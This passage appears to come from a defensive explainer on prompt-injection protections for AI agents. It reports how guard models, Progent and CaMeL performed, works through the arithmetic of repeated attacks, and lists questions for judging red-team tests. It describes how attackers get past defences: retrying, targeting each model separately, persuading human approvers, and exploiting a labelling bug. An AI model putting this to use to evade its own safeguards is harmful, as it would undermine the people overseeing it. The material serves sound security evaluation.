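Guard models barely helped. PromptGuard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 for human review but gave the right reason for only one of those, so a reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem. These guards look for foreign instructions or an agent that has abandoned its task, and these attacks involved neither.

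Progent stopped more than half of the attacks, because a rule on an argument applies whether the bad value came from an instruction or a false fact. Attacks succeeded where no rule limited the argument. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of the attacks by tracking where values came from, but the agent lost more than half of its usefulness. Choi and colleagues had also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answers, and they warn that writing complete policies is much harder outside a benchmark.

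### Attackers who try again

An attacker can often try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate within k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In late 2025, a single attack on a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent and all had that chance, the success rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. They are probably lower because some targets are harder than others, and once the easy ones have been breached, only the harder ones are left to attack. The figures fit well with a mixture in which 37% of targets can never be breached and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance, which would give rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures also fit, so the figures don't show that any target would withstand a thousand attempts.

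Newer models do much better. On Gray Swan's test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts, below the roughly 3.0% expected if the attempts were independent. This result isn't directly comparable with the older coding test, because a model's attack success rate can differ widely between settings.

An attacker can eventually get past a guard model by repeating an attack, but a fixed rule that blocks a structural attack once will block it every time. In the invented example of rules combined with Model X, a semantic attack has a 20% chance of success, so ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. The builder could reduce this to 49% by locking the attacker out after three refusals. A lockout works only if the software can tell that the attempts come from the same person, and it doesn't stop an attacker with a copy of the defence from practising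 in private.

### Questions for an assessor

Someone deciding whether to trust a combined defence can ask five questions about how its developers tested it.

1. What did the attackers know, and what could they write? The most useful test gives them the rules, the guard's instructions and the code, and lets them plant text anywhere an outsider could. If the system relies on labels, they should also try to get untrusted text labelled as trusted. A result against an attacker who doesn't know the defence is still worth having, but the report should say so.

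2. How many attempts did they get? A report should give the success rate for one attempt and for the largest number a real attacker could afford. It should also say whether attackers could practise on a copy first, and whether skilled people took part as well as automated tools.

3. Did they target each model-based part separately? An attack that aims at everything at once may fail because a disguise for one model weakens its effect on another, as probably happened in the test of Progent by Narisetty and colleagues. Evaluators should first find what misleads each model, then try to combine those attacks. Any person who approves actions is also a target. Narisetty and colleagues recommend testing attempts to talk that person into approving, and counting how often the system asks.

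4. What happens if one layer is lost? Evaluators can replace the guard with one that approves everything, then let attackers write new attacks for what remains. They can do the same with the human reviewer, as Shi and colleagues did when they had Progent accept every expansion of its rules. Doing this for each layer turns the four-condition test into an adaptive one. None of the adaptive tests described here did that, so they don't show how much a guard adds to fixed rules once attackers know about both.

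5. What did the developers prove, and what did they only sample? Zero successes in 108 attacks is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.7%, even if those attacks fairly represent what the system will face. A proof can cover every text an outsider might plant, as Dongol's theorem about withdrawing tools does for leaks, but only under its stated conditions. The software also has to match the design. In CaMeL's normal mode, Choi and colleagues found a bug that dropped the untrusted label from some values, and 23.1% of their attacks succeeded. An assessor should ask for evidence that the running program keeps its labels, as well as for the proof.
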